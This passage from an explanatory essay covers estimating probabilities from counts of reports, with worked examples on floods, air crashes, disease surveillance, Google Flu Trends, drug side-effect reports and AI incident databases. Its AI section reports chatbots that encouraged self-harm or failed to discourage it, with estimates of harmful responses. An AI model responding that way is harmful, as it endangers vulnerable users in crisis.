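2. Each event counts once, however many reports it produced.
3. The analyst knows what share of events people report, or has good reason to think the share is similar for all the things under comparison.
4. The analyst knows the exposure, meaning the number of people, machines, flights or years that the events came from.
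5. Someone has tested the count against a separate record of what happened.
6. The period ahead resembles the period of the count.

Doing the checks in this order saves work, because a list of forecasts fails the first check and cleaning cannot turn it into a list of events.

Take the river town's newspaper, which mentioned floods 55 times in a year and stolen bicycles 12 times. The first check removes 25 flood mentions and two theft mentions that had no event behind them, leaving 30 and 10. All 30 of the remaining flood stories are about the same flood, so the second check reduces them to one. The 10 theft stories are about 10 different thefts, which puts thefts ahead by ten to one. The official then compares the newspaper with the police log and finds that it reports about one theft in 20 but never misses a flood. Ten reported thefts therefore mean about 200 thefts. (The police log has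 gaps too, because some owners don't bother to report a theft.)

If the town has 4,000 bicycles, a bicycle's chance of being stolen in a year is about 5%. For floods, the exposure is the number of years, and one year is far too few. The official searches the newspaper's archive and finds two floods in 100 years, or 2% a year. With only two events, the true figure could be from about 0.2% to 7%.

For the fifth check, the official can ask local insurers how many bicycle claims they paid. The sixth check requires judgement. For example, if the council has just raised the levee, past floods are a poor guide to the next ten years.

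An analyst who wants a probability needs a count that passes all six checks, but a count that passes only some of them can still be useful. If it passes the first two, it gives a minimum number of events. If people report an unknown but steady share of events, the trend is right even though the level is too low.

### Fatal airliner crashes

It is very hard to hide the fatal crash of an airliner. The passengers have families, the aircraft has an insurer, and a government agency investigates. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted one fatal accident in 2023, out of about 37 million flights, and seven in 2024, out of about 40.6 million. Over the two years together, the rate was

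$$\frac{1 + 7}{37\text{ million} + 40.6\text{ million}} \approx 1 \text{ in } 10 \text{ million flights}$$

A passenger's chance of dying is lower still, since some people survive fatal accidents. Even with complete reporting, either year alone would have been a poor guide because the number of fatal accidents is so small. The 2023 count gives one in 37 million, and the 2024 count gives one in 6 million.

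Even here, the definition affects the count. IATA counts accidents and not attacks, so its total for 2024 leaves out an Azerbaijani airliner that crashed that December, killing 38 people, after air-defence fire damaged it. A traveller who wants the chance of a fatal crash from any cause would need to include that crash.

A count of near misses is a less reliable guide to probability because crews report many of them by choice. An airline that encourages its pilots to report them can look more dangerous than one that punishes pilots for doing so.

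### Diseases that doctors have to report

Doctors and laboratories must report certain diseases to health authorities, but the authorities often learn of only a small share of the cases. The official US count of Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, averaged about 35,000 cases a year from 2010 to 2018. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used insurance records to estimate that doctors diagnosed and treated about 476,000 people a year in the same period. Some of those patients probably didn't have the disease, but the official count clearly missed most cases.

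An incomplete count of reports could still show a trend. If doctors reported one case in 14 every year, a 20% rise in reports would mean a 20% rise in cases, even if nobody knew the true number in either year.

The share of Lyme disease cases that were counted changed in 2022, when states with a lot of the disease began to count a case on laboratory evidence alone, without a doctor's account of the symptoms. The national count jumped to 62,551, about 1.7 times the average for 2017 to 2019, and anyone unaware of the new rule could have mistaken the jump for an epidemic. In states with little Lyme disease, which still required the doctor's account, the rate rose by only about 10%.

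### Deaths among people one knows

The deaths people hear about among their relatives, friends and acquaintances also form a small count. Pachur found that people's estimates followed these deaths more closely than they followed the news, and also measured how well each source matched the true ranking of causes of death. In the table, a coefficient of 1 means that causes ten places higher in the true ranking are, on average, ten places higher in the source's ranking, and 0 means no link. The brackets give 95% intervals.

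| Study | Media coverage | Deaths in people's own circles |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 0.74 (0.51–0.96) | 0.92 (0.79–1.05) |
| Germany, 2005 | 0.74 (0.50–0.99) | 0.77 (0.56–0.97) |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 0.48 (0.18–0.78) | 0.80 (0.59–1.00) |

People's own circles did better in the American and Swiss data and about equally well in the German data. The intervals overlap in all three studies, so the advantage is likely but not certain.

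The third check may explain this. A family is as likely to hear about a grandfather's stroke as about a cousin's car crash, but a newspaper usually reports only the crash. However, one person's circle is a small sample. It may be enough to show that heart disease kills more people than road accidents, but it is too small for judging rare risks such as tornadoes, since most people will never know anyone who died in one.

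The coefficients for media coverage are fairly high, but they measure only how well coverage matches the order of the causes, on a list where the true death tolls range from a handful to hundreds of thousands. A ranking by coverage can correctly place heart disease above fireworks and still be useless for comparing homicide with suicide.

### Newspaper articles about war

A count that fails the first check may still predict something, if someone has tested it. *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (Caldara and Iacoviello, 2022) builds an index from newspaper articles about wars, terrorism and tension between states. One version uses ten newspapers and starts in 1985, and another uses three and starts in 1900. The index measures these articles as a share of all articles, so it doesn't rise just because newspapers print more. The data change slightly from time to time as duplicate articles are removed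 from the archive and missing ones are added.

Many of these articles are about events that people fear. *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* therefore splits the index in two. *The Pricing of Geopolitical Tensions over a Century*, a later paper that uses the data, says that one part captures expected events ("threats") and the other captures events that took place ("acts"). This split is close to the one between *B* and *N* × *m* in the formula for a mention count.

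Caldara and Iacoviello then compared the index with what happened in the economy. When the index rises, investment, employment and share prices tend to fall afterwards, and investment falls more in the industries most exposed to geopolitical trouble. Both threats and acts contribute. A higher index also goes with a higher probability of economic disaster. So an economist forecasting investment has good reason to look at it.

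The index doesn't give the probability of a war. A reading of 200 means that newspapers gave the subject twice the share of articles they gave it on average between 1985 and 2019, and the chance of war this year could still be 2% or 20%. The index jumped during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which ended without a war between the superpowers. It also jumped after the attacks of 11 September 2001, too late to warn of them.

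To get a probability from the index, an analyst would have to find every past month with a reading above some level and count how many came within a year of a new war. Big wars are so rare that even a century of newspapers would leave a wide margin of error. The newspapers are also American, British and Canadian, so the index may barely move before a war their readers care little about.

### Google Flu Trends

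A count that predicts well in one test may not keep doing so. In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like illness from the number of people who searched for certain phrases. Its engineers had compared 50 million common searches with the CDC's records of doctor visits and kept the 45 that matched best. On data set aside for testing, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, and they were available a week or two earlier.

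The following spring, the service underestimated the first wave of the swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season. Google revised the method, and the service then overestimated flu. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates were at times about double the CDC's figures. Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011. A simple projection from the CDC's figures, which were a few weeks old, was more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

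Part of the problem was the original match. Among 50 million candidate searches, some will follow the flu by chance, and the engineers had to throw out searches about high-school basketball, which is also played in winter. Search behaviour also changed. Healthy people look up flu symptoms when the news is full of flu, and Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, had led more people to search for the phrases Google was counting.

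The early test was genuine but covered only one ordinary winter. Anyone who had kept comparing the estimates with the CDC's figures could have seen the errors build up and corrected for them.

### Reports of drug side effects

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports in which doctors, patients and manufacturers describe harm that may have come from a product. It used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, and in a March 2026 press release it announced a single system to replace them.

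FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* states that the reports it receives about drugs "cannot be used to estimate the incidence of these events", so dividing the reports for a drug by its number of users does not give a probability. Nobody has to show that the drug caused the harm, and one report can list several drugs and several reactions without linking any drug to any reaction. Doctors and patients report by choice, and publicity affects how many do. Widely used drugs also collect more reports because more people take them. The new system carries a similar warning, quoted by the American law firm Reed Smith, about under-reporting and the lack of information on how often people use each product.

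The reports are useful for a narrower purpose. An analyst can check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. In this invented example, the drug is new and the reaction is liver failure:

| | Reports of liver failure | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 500 | 4% |
| All other drugs | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5% |

If the new drug were like the others, 0.5% of its 500 reports, or between two and three, would concern liver failure. It has 20. Dividing one share by the other gives what statisticians call the proportional reporting ratio:

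$$\frac{20 / 500}{5{,}000 / 1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{4\%}{0.5\%} = 8$$

This comparison doesn't require the number of users, because more users would raise the drug's liver failure reports and its total reports in the same proportion. If twice as many people took the drug, it would have about 40 reports of liver failure out of 1,000, and the share would still be 4%. The share would also stay the same if doctors reported only a tenth of all reactions, as long as they reported liver failure at the same rate as everything else. One common rule of thumb is to look further when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

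A ratio of 8 doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure eight times as likely. Doctors may prescribe it to people who already have liver disease, or a newspaper story about one death may have prompted the other 19 reports. The ratio can also hide a danger. If another 500 reports came in, all of a harmless rash, the drug would have 1,000 reports, and the share for liver failure would drop to 2% and the ratio to 4, even though the risk of liver failure hadn't changed.

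The ratio also doesn't show how probable the harm is. Twenty cases among 10,000 users would be one in 500, while twenty among 10 million would be one in 500,000. To find out which is closer, researchers have to follow a known group of patients who take the drug and compare them with similar patients who don't.

### Counts of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A larger monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects incidents from the news automatically, and its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026. The 55% rise in the AI Incident Database's count does not by itself show that AI became 55% more dangerous in a year.

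Most of the entries describe things that have happened, so these counts do much better on the first check than a list of expert warnings. Duplicates are a bigger problem. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found 77 matches for 2025, but only three were left after they removed the many repeats and the stories about the general problem with no particular victim. The same filtering reduced the eight matches for 2024 to one. Combining databases can add more duplicates, because, as *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) points out, the same incident may be in more than one of them.

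An entry can also stand for a huge number of events. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. They estimated that these covered between about 10,000 and 110,000 instances of harm. Two of the entries account for almost all of those instances, and one of the two is based on a statement by OpenAI about how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thinking.

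Reporting is uneven and changes over time. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases built from media reports overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that they favour sudden and alarming events over harm that builds up slowly. Growing interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. These two effects push the count in opposite directions, so a correction fitted to 2024 data may be wrong by 2027.

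The people who maintain a database affect the count too. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026, compared with 108 in Atherton's earlier roundup for November 2025 to January 2026. At least 15 of the newer entries are about Kosovo, because reports of faked videos around an election there led Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases. Another new entry is about a wrongful arrest from 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

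Other evidence doesn't show a simple rise of 55%. In a business survey reported by Stanford HAI, the share of businesses that had experienced an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, though those affected tended to have more incidents each. The OECD (2025) observed that incidents seemed to be getting more media attention but had fallen as a share of all AI news.

Then there is exposure. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm Americans had with chatbots, and in how many the chatbot responded badly:

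| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Almost halved |

On these figures, total harm rose while each conversation became safer. A company checking whether its safeguards work needs the last row, and a health service planning for patients needs the middle one. The figures are rough, partly because they rely on one company's data for the whole industry. The shares of bad responses also come from deliberately difficult test conversations, so 60% is probably much too high for ordinary ones. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in their estimates, they put the chance that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen at only 59%.

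Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to run the fifth check because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days, along with the miles they drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, so one accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. Shifting the dates by up to six months to allow for slow reporting didn't raise the correlation much. The database had no self-driving incidents in more than half of the months, while companies reported at least one collision every month.

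California's count includes minor scrapes, so the database might do better on serious crashes alone. Still, it fails this test badly, and most other kinds of AI harm have no compulsory record to compare it with. Abraham and colleagues treat a month with no recorded incident as "absence of evidence", which is the right way to read a gap in any record that depends on journalists.

### Weighing what experts mention

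A risk that has never occurred has no events to count, so every mention of it fails the first check. The mentions may still be informative, because people who study a subject sometimes foresee problems. An analyst can treat each mention as evidence and ask how much more often experts name events that later happen than events that don't.

Suppose the council's official gives a new kind of fraud a 5% chance of happening next year, and then reads a consultant's report that names it. In the past, the consultant has named 60% of the events that went on to happen and 20% of those that didn't, so a mention is three times as likely if the event is coming. The calculation is easiest with odds. A chance of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and the mention multiplies the first number by three:

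$$\frac{1}{19} \times 3 = \frac{3}{19} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = \frac{3}{3 + 19} \approx 14\%$$

Further mentions multiply the odds again, but only if the writers reached their views independently:

| What the official has read | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One mention | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Two independent mentions | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| Three independent mentions | 27 to 19 | 59% |
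| Three copies of one source | 3 to 19 | 14% |

The last two rows both have a mention count of three. If the second and third consultants copied the line from the first, they would have included it whether or not the fraud was coming, so their mentions add no evidence. Real cases often fall between copying and full independence, since consultants who never read each other's work may still all have read the same newspaper. The official should find and count the separate pieces of evidence behind the mentions.

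The experts who did not mention the risk matter as well. Suppose the official reads ten independent reports, all by consultants with the same record, and three of them name the fraud. A consultant stays silent about 40% of the events that are coming and 80% of those that aren't, so each silence halves the odds. Three mentions and seven silences give

$$\frac{1}{19} \times 3^3 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^7 \approx \frac{1}{90} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P \approx 1\%$$

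The same three mentions that raised the probability from 5% to 59% now leave it below 5%. This holds only if all ten consultants considered the fraud and had room to include it, because a report on flooding that leaves out fraud is not evidence for or against it.

The weakest part of the calculation is the factor of three. It should come from the expert's record, but for unprecedented events there may be no record. If the true factor is 1.5, three independent mentions raise a probability of 5% to only 15%. The factor is 1 for an expert who names every conceivable risk, or for a company whose lawyers list everything that could go wrong. An official who can't justify one factor should try several and report the range.

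### When the checks fail

Most counts of mentions will fail at least one check, so they are best used as a list of things to look into. The MIT website on AI risk keeps separate collections for risks named in documents, incidents that have happened and experts' severity ratings. A register can do the same with separate columns.

Suppose the river town's official reads the registers of 30 neighbouring councils and finds flooding in 28 of them and the failure of a bridge in two. Both go on the list. The official then defines each event and estimates its likelihood from past cases or, if there are none, from the steps that would lead to it. Bridge failure could be more likely than flooding, since the two councils that listed it may be the only ones that sent an engineer to look underneath. It is best to hide the counts until the estimates are finished, because anyone who has seen them will find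 it hard to give bridge failure the higher likelihood.
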